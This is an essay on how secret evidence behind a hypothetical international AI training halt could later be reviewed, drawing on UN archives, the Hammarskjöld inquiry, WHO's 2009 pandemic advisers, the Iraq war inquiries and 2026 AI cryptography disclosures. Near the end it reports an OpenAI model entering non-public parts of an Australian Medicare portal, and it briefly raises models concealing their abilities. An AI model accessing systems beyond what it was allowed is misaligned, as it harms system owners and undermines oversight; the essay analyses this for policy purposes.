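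Some UN files have no opening date. The UN Compensation Commission paid people, companies and governments for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Rules from the United Nations (2019) bar the general public from seeing the Commission's restricted records and require that the names of individual claimants never become public. Governments may see the claims they submitted, and the UN normally disposes of claim files seven years after the final payment or, if a claim failed, seven years after the decision. Permanent secrecy makes sense for claimants' personal details but would be much harder to defend for the technical findings behind an AI halt.

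All these are exceptions to the more open rules for ordinary Secretariat records, which the Secretary-General set out in two bulletins in February 2007. The bulletins start from the principle that the UN's work should be open, and list reasons for secrecy such as danger to individuals, the security of member states and promises of confidentiality to outsiders. Staff mark information "confidential" if its release could reasonably be expected to damage the UN's work, and "strictly confidential" if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Confidential records open automatically after 20 years, while strictly confidential ones come up for review then and every five years afterwards.

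An ordinary confidential paper from 2003 therefore opened in 2023, while a confidential UNMOVIC paper from the same year will not be considered for release until 2038. The standard of damage to "the work of the United Nations" is also rather broad, since evidence of a serious mistake could damage an organisation's work because it was true. A rule for AI halt records would be safer if it listed the harms that justify secrecy and excluded embarrassment to the agency.

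The UN has sometimes opened records much faster than its rules require. Officials reviewed the archives of Kofi Annan and Ban Ki-moon for immediate disclosure when each left office as Secretary-General. According to UN Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the UN digitised both collections and the vast majority of the files are online. The reviewers could ask colleagues who still remembered the papers, which nobody will be able to do with UNMOVIC's files in 2068.

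Paper files can be legally open but unavailable in practice. The UN Archives closed its New York reading room on 1 June 2026 to prepare for a move, and does not expect to reopen it before 2028. Meanwhile, it gives priority to UN staff and national delegations and accepts no requests to digitise documents. A researcher may therefore have to wait two years or more for an open file that hasn't been digitised, while a diplomat from the country it concerns may be able to get it now.

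Later disclosure and review also depend on whether staff keep proper records. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2013), which audits bodies across the UN system, recommended making the Secretary-General and agency heads accountable for ensuring that every office under them ran a basic records programme. A new AI agency working under pressure, with its council meeting at short notice, could easily end up with an incomplete file even if nobody meant to hide anything.

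### Evidence that states keep for themselves

The UN has the files in the UNMOVIC and Syrian cases, but much of the evidence behind an AI halt might never leave the country that collected it. An intelligence service could show the agency's director a summary, or a few pages in a secure room, and take them away afterwards. Originator control would then apply to material that the agency did not possess and perhaps could not describe accurately.

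The UN has faced this difficulty in its inquiry into the death of Dag Hammarskjöld, its second Secretary-General. In September 1961 he was flying to ceasefire talks with the leader of Katanga, a province that had broken away from the Congo, when his plane crashed near Ndola in what is now Zambia, killing him and the 15 others aboard. The colonial authorities' inquiry blamed pilot error, while a UN commission in 1962 could not establish the cause. Several governments and mining interests had opposed UN policy in Katanga, and suspicions of an attack persisted.

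New research revived the case half a century later. Charles Southall, a former American naval officer, said that on the night of the crash, at a listening station in Cyprus, he heard a recording of a pilot describing an attack on the plane. If the recording existed, the obvious place to look was the secret archives of the United States or its allies, but no government has produced it. The General Assembly asked for a panel to examine the new evidence, and since 2017 Mohamed Chande Othman, a former chief justice of Tanzania, has led the inquiry alone.

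Othman has no power to enter a national archive or order the release of a document. The inquiry therefore asked the governments most likely to hold relevant records to appoint senior, independent officials to search their own intelligence, security and defence files. Some searches turned up useful material, but some governments replied briefly that they had found nothing, or went long periods without replying. Othman wrote in 2017 that member states now had the burden of proving that they had searched fully, including in records that were still classified. Othman has found it plausible that an attack or some other outside threat caused the crash, and concluded in 2022 that governments almost certainly still held important undisclosed information.

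These conclusions must be tentative because, when a government reports that it has found nothing, Othman cannot easily tell whether the document never existed, someone destroyed it, or the searcher overlooked or concealed it. Even honest officials may depend on an intelligence service to tell them which files to open, as the Kennedy review board did with the CIA. After more than sixty years, few of the operational reasons for secrecy can still apply, but a government may want to protect an old partnership with another service, or its own reputation, for much longer than it needs to protect a source.

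An AI agency would have its best chance to avoid this before a halt takes effect. A state that wants a halt needs the agency to accept its intelligence, so the agency can ask for something in return, such as a promise to preserve the originals and show them to later reviewers. The state could refuse, and in an emergency the agency might have to act anyway. But once the halt is in force, the agency has much less leverage, and after sixty years it may have only the General Assembly's appeals to rely on.

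### The WHO's secret flu advisers

A new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, WHO's Director-General can declare an international health emergency after taking advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Margaret Chan did so on 25 April, the first use of this power. On 11 June, again on the committee's advice, she declared a pandemic by raising the alert to Phase 6. The declaration brought into effect contracts between several governments and vaccine makers, which committed a great deal of public money.

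Much of the evidence about the virus was public, but WHO kept the names of the committee's members secret, except the chair's, to protect them from lobbying and political pressure. The outbreak turned out milder than many experts had feared, and governments had vaccine left over. By early 2010, critics were accusing WHO of exaggerating the danger under the influence of drug companies. In June, Paul Flynn, a British member of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, criticised WHO in a report for a lack of transparency and said that governments had wasted large sums. The same month, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism jointly reported on the industry ties of experts who had helped to write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance.

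WHO published the members' names in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. Several had ties to makers of flu vaccines or antiviral drugs, such as paid consulting or research funding for their laboratories. Such ties are common among flu specialists and do not show that anyone gave dishonest advice. But governments had acted on the members' advice for over a year without being able to consider these ties, and suspicion was already high when WHO released the names.

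By then WHO had set up a committee to review the regulations and its response to the pandemic. Harvey Fineberg, president of the American Institute of Medicine, chaired it. As the committee explains in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), it opened every plenary session to governments, outside organisations and the press. It took evidence from Flynn, the *BMJ*'s editor and other critics, as well as from vaccine companies. Its members could read internal WHO documents after signing non-disclosure agreements. Before its last meeting, in March 2011, it published draft conclusions so that governments and others could comment.

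The committee was not fully independent. The Director-General had proposed the review, and WHO convened it. John Mackenzie, who had chaired the Emergency Committee, was at first a member of the group reviewing that committee's advice. He had to resign during the review, along with three other members, and gave evidence as a witness. His appointment was odd, and it is unlikely to have reassured critics who already thought that WHO was protecting its friends.

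Fineberg's committee found no evidence that companies had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions, and it noted that no critic had produced direct evidence that they had. It also addressed the claim that WHO had rushed to declare Phase 6 to benefit vaccine makers. WHO had waited until there was undeniable evidence that the virus was spreading in communities in more than one region of the world, which it would have had little reason to do if its aim had been to activate the vaccine contracts.

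This is fairly strong evidence against a crude conspiracy, and the public could not have obtained all of it without reviewers who read the internal papers. It is weaker evidence against subtler influence. An adviser who has worked with vaccine companies for years may sincerely come to see vaccines as the natural response to an outbreak, and this would leave no incriminating email. The committee could look for improper pressure in documents and interviews, but it could not test whether different advisers would have led to a different decision.

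The committee was more critical of the secrecy itself. It accepted that WHO had meant well and had followed its practice for other expert groups, which was usually to name the members at the end of a meeting. But many of those groups met for a single day, while the Emergency Committee served for more than a year. Keeping the names secret for that long had fed the suspicion that WHO had something to hide. The committee recommended that WHO disclose the identity, background and interests of such advisers when it proposes to appoint them.

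The committee held that critics should judge WHO's pandemic declaration by what WHO knew at the time. Any review of a precaution faces this problem of hindsight. Early reports from Mexico had led many experts to expect a more severe pandemic, and the uncertainty lasted well past the time when governments had to order vaccine. The committee also found serious faults in how WHO described the threat. WHO's formal criteria for a pandemic concerned how far a virus had spread, but one of its web pages also mentioned enormous numbers of deaths and illness. WHO removed that phrase without explanation in May 2009, a month before the declaration. To suspicious readers, WHO seemed to have changed its definition to fit a mild virus. An agency with the power to halt AI training could arouse the same suspicion if it quietly reworded its criteria for a halt shortly before applying them.

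The Fineberg review had two large advantages over the sealed UN archives. It reported less than two years after the declaration, while the decision-makers could still answer questions and WHO could still change its procedures. It could also publish its reasoning almost in full, because little of the underlying science was secret. Reviewers of an AI halt could report as quickly, but their published report would often have to leave out the test result on which their conclusion depended.

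WHO now names its emergency advisers much earlier. In 2013 it published the names of the members of its MERS coronavirus committee while the committee was still working, and it has done the same in later emergencies, with information about members' interests. Amendments to the regulations that took effect for most countries in September 2025 require the Director-General to tell member states who sat on an Emergency Committee and what its views were, but the committee's discussions remain private.

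WHO has also become more willing to disclose disagreement among its advisers. In July 2022 its committee on mpox could not agree whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway and said publicly that nine members had been against and six in favour. WHO published the arguments on both sides. An AI agency could release the same kind of information on the day of a halt without exposing an intercept or an attack method. It would need to protect its advisers, who might face heavier pressure than flu experts do, from companies with billions at stake and perhaps from foreign intelligence services. But WHO's experience in 2009 suggests that an agency that keeps its advisers' identities secret can lose much of the trust it needs while its decision is still in force.

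## What did inquiries into the Iraq war learn from evidence that had been secret?

The most important evidence behind the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was secret, unlike the mostly public science that the reviewers of WHO's pandemic declaration could rely on. Governments later opened an unusual amount of this secret evidence. The United States and Britain had argued that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and working towards nuclear ones. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led search team, found that Iraq had been doing neither. Four main inquiries read the secret files to find out how the governments came to believe otherwise, and all four found serious weaknesses in the evidence. The first reported nearly sixteen months after the invasion, and the last thirteen years after.

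### What the governments claimed and what they had

Britain published its case in a dossier on 24 September 2002. In the foreword, the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote that he believed the intelligence had shown "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still making chemical and biological weapons. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which weighs reports from Britain's intelligence agencies and briefs ministers, had made a weaker judgement. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), it had judged that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents, the poisons and germs used in such weapons. The government also conceded in the dossier that Iraq could not build a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective.

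Even the JIC's more careful judgement rested on thin evidence. In March 2002 the JIC had described its intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". UN inspectors had left in 1998, and Britain extrapolated its figures for Iraq's remaining stocks from the inspectors' records of what they could not account for. Officials warned that precise figures were hard to reach because nobody outside Iraq knew exactly what it had made or destroyed. Ministers nevertheless used the figures more and more as the test of Iraq's honesty, although Iraq could hardly pass that test if it no longer had the weapons.

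The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the American case against Iraq to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs and described trucks that he said Iraq had fitted out to make biological weapons. The Council could hear the recordings but could not check Powell's interpretation of them. The main source for the trucks was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making the story up. The German intelligence service controlled access to him, so American officers could not question him before the war and had to work from second-hand reports.

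Secrecy inside the British government did similar damage. On 11 September 2002 the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) issued a new report that helped to strengthen the dossier, but did not show it to the Defence Intelligence Staff's weapons experts, who could have advised on it. Two of those experts wrote down their doubts about the dossier's wording, but the Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that other members of the JIC knew of these doubts. SIS later withdrew the report as unreliable.

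### The inquiries of 2004 and 2005

Neither government was eager for an independent inquiry. The House of Commons voted down three opposition motions for one in 2003. In January 2004 the departing head of the weapons search told the US Senate that "we were almost all wrong", and President George W. Bush decided to appoint a commission. Blair then had to agree to an inquiry too.

The Senate Intelligence Committee, a standing committee of Congress that did not need the president to appoint it, had been investigating since June 2003. It interviewed more than 200 people and examined the reports behind the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the American agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. In July 2004 it published about 500 pages, with many passages blacked out. It found that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support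 in it.

The committee waited until after that November's presidential election to address the harder political question of how officials had used the intelligence in public, and it did not publish an answer until June 2008. It concluded that many of the administration's claims about weapons matched what the agencies believed but left out the agencies' disagreements. It also found that the intelligence did not support claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

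Blair's committee worked faster. It was appointed on 3 February 2004, according to a statement by its chair, Robin Butler, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, and it published its report on 14 July. Butler was a former head of the civil service, and his committee had to examine the pre-war intelligence on weapons and compare it with what investigators had found since, as Stinson (2004) explains in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

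Butler's committee read the JIC's assessments and the agents' reports they were based on. *Whitehall and the Iraq War* (Aldrich, 2005) recounts that the committee found SIS had no agents with first-hand knowledge of Iraq's nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. SIS had withdrawn some of its reports since the invasion without telling everyone who had received them. The Independent reported that Butler said "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear" and called the dossier's omission of the JIC's warnings a serious failing. The committee found no deliberate distortion. It reproduced long extracts from the JIC's papers so readers could compare the secret wording with the public wording.

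Bush's commission reported on 31 March 2005, after nearly fourteen months. Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, chaired it. The commission had wide access to the intelligence agencies' files and read some of the president's daily intelligence briefs, which the White House had kept from the Senate committee. It found the briefs more alarmist and less nuanced than the October estimate. It published its report but kept a fuller version secret. It concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It traced the claims about biological weapons largely to Curveball and found that serious doubts about him within the CIA had not reached Powell. Bush had not authorised the commission to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

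Butler's committee and the Senate's first report also put most of the blame on the agencies. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, found this explanation badly incomplete. American assessments of Iraq had become far more dramatic and certain within a few months in 2002, which a long-standing weakness in the agencies would not explain. The timing suggests political influence, though the inquiries found little evidence that anyone had ordered analysts to change their conclusions. Aldrich gives reasons to think honest error played a large part. German intelligence also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, although its government opposed the war. And many of the analysts who overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002 had underestimated them before the Gulf War of 1991 and did not want to be embarrassed again.

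### Chilcot and the wider question

Gordon Brown, who had succeeded Blair, announced another British inquiry in June 2009, as the last combat troops prepared to leave Iraq. Its chair, John Chilcot, was a retired civil servant who had served on Butler's committee. He later told MPs, in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015), that Butler's narrow remit had left many questions unanswered. Chilcot's inquiry covered the political decisions, the invasion and the occupation, from the summer of 2001 to July 2009.

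The government promised Chilcot access to all its records. According to the introduction to the report of the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the evidence came from more than 150,000 documents and more than 150 witnesses, 35 of whom gave evidence in private. The inquiry published its 2.6-million-word report in July 2016, seven years after it began.

Chilcot was blunter than Butler about Blair's presentation of the intelligence. The inquiry found that the intelligence had not established beyond doubt what Blair said it had, and that he had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It based this view on a comparison of Blair's foreword to the dossier with the JIC assessments of the time, not on hindsight. It found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, and said the JIC should have made clear how its own judgements differed from the foreword.

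The inquiry also found that neither the JIC nor the policymakers had considered the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. They took Iraq's denials as further deceit and attributed the inspectors' failure to find weapons to Iraq's skill at hiding them. An AI agency that suspected a model of concealing its abilities could make a similar mistake by reading a harmless test result as a sign of deception.

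Because the Chilcot inquiry started late, it could take into account that SIS had withdrawn a significant proportion of the intelligence behind the JIC's assessments and the dossier. SIS did so in September 2004, two months after the Butler review reported. A quick review of an AI halt could also finish before a source was discredited, and might then need a short supplement.

### The dispute over Cabinet minutes and Blair's notes to Bush

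Chilcot's committee could read almost any British document but needed the government's permission to publish it. It wanted to quote from Cabinet minutes and Blair's private notes to Bush, which British governments do not normally release. In January 2011 the Cabinet Secretary, Gus O'Donnell, refused to release the notes, arguing that publication could harm relations between countries and inhibit exchanges between leaders, according to the timeline in the BBC's *Iraq Inquiry* (2016). Chilcot replied that the inquiry might be unable to publish the evidence for some of its conclusions, as Gulf Times' *Blair Bush notes will remain secret* reported.

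Ministers were also resisting a Freedom of Information Act request for the Cabinet minutes of March 2003. In July 2012 the Attorney General, Dominic Grieve, overrode a ruling that the minutes should be released. He argued that ministers must have the confidence to challenge each other in private, especially on the most sensitive issues (quoted in Mokrosinska 2022, *Necessary but Illegitimate*).

This argument is serious because people may speak less freely if they expect early publication, but the minutes gave it little support in this case. The Cabinet met in private on 17 March 2003 to endorse the use of force. The inquiry found that ministers had shown little appetite to question the legal advice, and the minutes record no substantive discussion of it. Minutes can omit dissent, so the inquiry also checked the Cabinet Secretary's notebooks for material omissions.

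The dispute delayed the report because Chilcot would not start Maxwellisation until he knew which evidence he could publish. In this step, a British inquiry shows draft criticisms to the people concerned and lets them respond. Chilcot had hoped to begin it in October 2013. O'Donnell's successor, Jeremy Heywood, agreed in January 2014 to the use of Cabinet material and in May to the use of the exchanges with Bush, but settling the details took until the end of September. Agreement on the Blair–Bush exchanges alone took 13 months, according to Channel 4 News' *Whitehall took 13 months over Bush/Blair letters* (2015).

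The drafts went out from October 2014, a year later than planned, but that year explains only part of the delay. Chilcot admitted he had underestimated how long the documents would take to analyse, and in June 2015 some of the people he had criticised had still not replied.

The inquiry was eventually able to publish most of what it wanted. It quoted or summarised about 7,000 documents and put some 1,800 on its website. It published five Cabinet discussions of Iraq in full and, with some cuts, 29 of the 30 notes from Blair to Bush that it cited. Blair began one of these notes, written in July 2002, eight months before the invasion, with "I will be with you, whatever", and then set out the difficulties. The government insisted that these releases set no precedent, so a future inquiry may have to argue the same points again. A treaty on AI halts could avoid this by settling in advance what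 reviewers may publish and how long a state has to object.

### Choosing which secrets to release

A government can also mislead the public before a decision by choosing which evidence to release. Dudding's *Spinning Secrets* calls this selective declassification, in which officials formally release limited material to serve a political aim and keep conflicting material secret. One of its main examples is the October 2002 estimate.

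Congress had asked for the estimate before voting on whether to authorise war. The agencies delivered 92 secret pages on 1 October, and the administration released an unclassified paper. Officials had prepared this paper over the summer, before analysts began work on the estimate, but the administration presented it as a summary of the estimate's main judgements. The paper left out many of the estimate's caveats and stated some of its judgements as fact.

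The worst distortion concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs. The government's leading nuclear scientists, at the Energy Department, thought they were for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The public paper mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but it did not mention that these specialists included the people who knew most about centrifuges. It also said that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, although the State Department's bureau did not think the evidence made a compelling case.

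The estimate became public in stages. In July 2003 a former diplomat, Joseph Wilson, publicly disputed the claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger. Bush and his vice president authorised an aide to share the secret estimate with a *New York Times* reporter, and ten days later the White House released the estimate's eight pages of key judgements. These were more balanced than the 2002 paper. They named the dissenting agencies, included the State Department bureau's view that the uranium claims were "highly dubious", and recorded low confidence about whether Saddam would share weapons with al-Qaeda. The government released a heavily redacted version of the whole estimate in 2004, then fuller versions in 2015 and 2018 that contained five pages of dissent about the tubes.

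The Senate had voted on the war long before then. Senators could read the secret version in a secure room in 2002, but few did. The *Washington Post* counted six who had read beyond its summary, while *The Hill* found 22 who said they had read it. Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, and Patrick Leahy both cited the reservations in it as a reason for voting against the war. John Kerry, who had not read it, relied on the public paper and voted in favour.

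Dudding thinks Congress would probably have refused Bush such broad authority if it had known how weak the intelligence was. This is plausible but hard to establish. The Senate voted for the war by 77 to 23, and the majority included some senators who said they had read the secret estimate. Senators who read it would have seen a real dispute about nuclear weapons, but the estimate was also wrong about chemical and biological ones.

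An AI agency could mislead in the same way by publishing the one test in which a model looked dangerous and withholding five in which it did not. It could also omit that its own cybersecurity specialists disagreed with the finding. The agency could be required to report such dissents and the dissenters' expertise, since neither would reveal an attack method.

### Why some inquiries learned more than others

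Two British inquiries in 2003 had got much less from the files than Butler later did. The government refused to give the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee direct access to the JIC's assessments, although the committee heard some extracts in private. The heads of the intelligence agencies did not reply to its letters. The committee still concluded that the dossier's claims were probably well founded on the intelligence then available.

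Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had access to secret material and reported that Britain had its own reliable sources in Iraq. Within a year, Butler's committee read the agents' reports and contradicted this. Aldrich thinks the Intelligence and Security Committee had only limited access to secrets and had to take some of what the agencies told it on trust. Reviewers of an AI halt would therefore need the test transcripts and the original intelligence reports, since even a secret summary can repeat its writers' mistakes.

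Lord Hutton, a judge, had a much narrower task but published far more raw evidence. He investigated the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert who had spoken to a journalist about the dossier, and reported in January 2004. He decided that the reliability of the intelligence was outside his remit, but his inquiry put internal government emails on its website. Readers could learn more about the case for war from one of these emails than from Hutton's conclusions. In it, a week before the dossier came out, Blair's chief of staff warned that the draft did "nothing to demonstrate a threat, let alone an imminent threat".

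The Chilcot inquiry had access to the files and a remit to examine what ministers did with them. It published enough of the evidence behind its conclusions for readers to dispute them. In a roundtable on the report published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, one contributor argues that the evidence could support a more favourable view of Blair's influence in Washington. Blair had helped persuade Bush to go through the UN, against the advice of some of Bush's officials.

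The breadth of Chilcot's inquiry made it slow. He told MPs that an inquiry could have a tight deadline or a full account of nine years, but not both. He had considered an interim report but decided against it, partly because it would have meant going through Maxwellisation twice. Butler's review took five months, which suggests that reviewers can answer a narrow question quickly. The most urgent question about a halt, whether the evidence supported the order, would also be narrow.

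None of these inquiries could see all the American and British evidence. The Chilcot inquiry could read American documents only if the US government had shared them with the British government, and most of the senior Bush administration officials it approached declined to meet it. If one member state reviewed an AI halt, it would have similarly limited access to other members' documents and officials.

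### Were the facts worth having so late?

Defenders of later review can fairly say that the inquiries settled a bitter dispute about facts. In 2003 many people believed that Blair's office had invented the intelligence, while Blair was asking critics to be patient until the weapons were found. The inquiries had the documents to reject both positions. Their findings also led to some reforms. Blair accepted Butler's conclusions in Parliament on the day they were published (Hansard, 2004). In 1994, partly to save money, SIS had merged its quality-control sections with the teams that gathered intelligence. After Butler's report, it put a senior officer in charge of improving the checks.

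The objection is that these findings could not undo the invasion. By the time British combat forces left in 2009, the war had killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). The findings also came too late for voters to use them fully. Americans re-elected Bush before either the Silberman–Robb report or the Senate's findings on his administration's public claims came out. Blair had been out of office for nine years when Chilcot reported.

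Chilcot's findings suggest that the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) could have reviewed its judgements before the invasion. In the months beforehand, the UN inspectors in Iraq found no evidence of weapons programmes. On 7 March 2003, thirteen days before the invasion, their head, Hans Blix, gave the Security Council a report that undercut the view that Iraq was preventing them from doing their work. The inquiry concluded that this report should certainly have prompted the JIC to reassess its judgements, but the JIC had not formally done so since the previous September. It could have done so in secret, without releasing any documents.

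### Where a halt differs from a war

A halt would be much easier to reverse than an invasion. The developer could resume training from a saved copy of the model, although it would have lost months of work and perhaps some staff and customers. A review as quick as Butler's could report in time for the agency to lift the hypothetical six-month halt early. But a hurried review could do serious harm if it persuaded the agency to lift a halt that was preventing a disaster.

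The facts behind an AI halt might be harder to settle than they were in Iraq. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could visit the suspected sites and question Iraqi scientists. After a halt, evaluators could test the paused model again, but they could not examine the more capable model that further training might have produced.

Domestic politics also did much to bring about the Iraq inquiries. Opposition parties, bereaved families and the press kept demanding answers, and Blair still resisted an independent inquiry until Bush agreed to one in the United States. An international agency has no opposition party or voters, and the governments that supported a halt might prefer not to revisit it. A review may never happen unless the treaty requires one and gives the reviewers a right to the original evidence.

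## How has evidence about dangerous AI capabilities been withheld and disclosed so far?

AI developers and governments already keep some evidence of dangerous capabilities secret, although nobody has used it to order a halt. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and set no date for telling the public more.

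Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and lets a computer check who sent them. Banks, hospitals and armies all depend on it, so a working method for breaking it would be very hazardous evidence. It could stay hazardous for longer than the grid flaws in the invented case, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and people have to replace the affected algorithms everywhere they use them. The US National Security Agency, or NSA (2026), warned on 2 December that some devices may be hard to update during their working lives, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A new algorithm can't protect messages that someone has already copied, so there could still be a reason to keep the method secret after the algorithms have been replaced.

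### A week of partial announcements

Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published the mathematics of a different finding, a theoretical attack on two standards for post-quantum cryptography. These newer algorithms are designed to withstand quantum computers, future machines that could break much of today's encryption. Outside cryptographers could read Anthropic's papers, and within days they judged the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, as the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

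Two days after those papers, in its notice of 2 December, the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these, together with existing worries about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The two documents do not contradict each other, because a threat can be significant without being immediate. But since the discoveries were secret, readers had no evidence to judge how worried to be.

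Some of them mistook Anthropic's two findings for one. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's notice to the published papers. The link was wrong, though it was a natural guess because officials had not described the discoveries. It was also potentially harmful, because the published papers cast some doubt on the standards that the NSA wanted everyone to adopt, and an organisation that believed the link might have had a reason to delay adopting them.

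On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), clarified to journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms, which were in current use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

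By then investors were making their own guesses. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe in *The world is not ending* how cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose. They present the joint statement as part of a coordinated effort by the companies and the Trump administration to calm people after a chaotic week, and an unnamed US official told them that nobody needed to hoard food.

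### What outsiders could and could not check

The most important missing fact was how severe the weaknesses were. Neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the weaknesses only undermine some of the mathematical assumptions behind the algorithms or break the algorithms completely, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*. An ordinary company would need to know this to decide whether to plan a careful upgrade or set aside all other work to upgrade immediately.

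The discoveries are unlikely to be an exaggeration, because two competing companies reported them and a foreign government's experts called the discovery valid. But these confirmations are less independent than they look. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made it and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA. Outsiders cannot tell whether British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves or accepted the American assessment. It is also unclear from the joint statement whether the two companies found the same weakness, so one company's discovery may not confirm the other's.

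The companies' own behaviour is somewhat better evidence. Both had planned to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but are bringing the switch forward to the first half of 2027. The change is expensive and risky, and outsiders will be able to observe part of it, because anyone who connects to a website can see which kinds of encryption it accepts. Bringing it forward suggests the companies believe what they told the public, though it doesn't prove they are right.

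The companies wrote in the joint statement that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't currently check whether they told the government within a day or after two months. A date would help an attacker much less than the attack method, which must stay secret. The companies may fear that dates would reveal something about their unreleased models. If so, that reason should weaken once they have released those models or better ones, and they could then publish the dates while still withholding the attack method.

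The companies also had a stake in how the public understood the findings. They used the same statement to argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, at a time when some people wanted to restrict such work. Their argument may well be correct, but the public learned about the evidence from two companies that wanted to continue the research that had produced it, and from a government that was promoting American leadership in AI. They could have released evidence selectively, as happened in the distorted American case against Iraq, although there is no sign that they did.

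Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of algorithms, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack would run on ordinary computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his analysis alongside a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince had been at a company briefed on the matter, and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another common method, were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier passed on a source's claim that one elliptic curve was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" in an unusual sense. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

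Valsorda's inference shows how hard it is to give useful instructions while keeping the reason for them secret. Officials have to tell people which systems to replace, and each detail narrows down what the weakness could be. The agency behind an AI halt would have the same difficulty. If it stopped only one kind of training, rivals could make a good guess about where the dangerous capability came from, but stopping every kind to hide this would also halt developers who had nothing to do with the danger.

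According to Soghoian, the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing further access if they spoke. Academic cryptographers stayed largely silent about the secret research, so the public debate took place mostly among people who did not know the details. If an AI agency gave secret briefings to most independent experts on a dangerous capability, it might get better advice but leave few of them free to criticise the halt.

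Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which the companies say have always existed. The NSA employs many mathematicians and has long kept its codebreaking successes secret. There is no evidence that it knew, and only people with access to classified information could find out. If it did know, an earlier warning might have allowed a slower and cheaper transition. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it is weighted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. A later review of the December warnings would therefore need to establish when officials first had the evidence, as well as whether it was sound.

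The secrecy is easier to accept in this case than it would be in a halt, partly because the advice made sense without the secret. An executive order had already moved the federal deadline for post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030 because of the danger from quantum computers. A company that distrusted the NSA could follow its advice and still be better protected. But a developer that stopped training for six months because of a false alarm would have lost the time and gained little.

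The other is that anyone competent could check the evidence once it was public, because a mathematical attack either works or does not. If the attack were practical, the companies could demonstrate it now, without revealing their method, by breaking a test key made by outsiders. Evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities rarely allow such a clear demonstration.

### How late people heard about AI incidents

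The companies had a strong safety reason to withhold the cryptographic attacks. Several incidents involving AI agents in 2026 also took months to become public, but for more ordinary reasons.

On 18 June an OpenAI model entered parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, that the government says were not public. OpenAI noticed in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity after a separate incident in July. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to Services Australia, the agency responsible, at a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff read the email on 11 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, four days later. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for more details until 22 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives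 the fullest timeline. The public learned of the breach around 24 September, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for taking far too long, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

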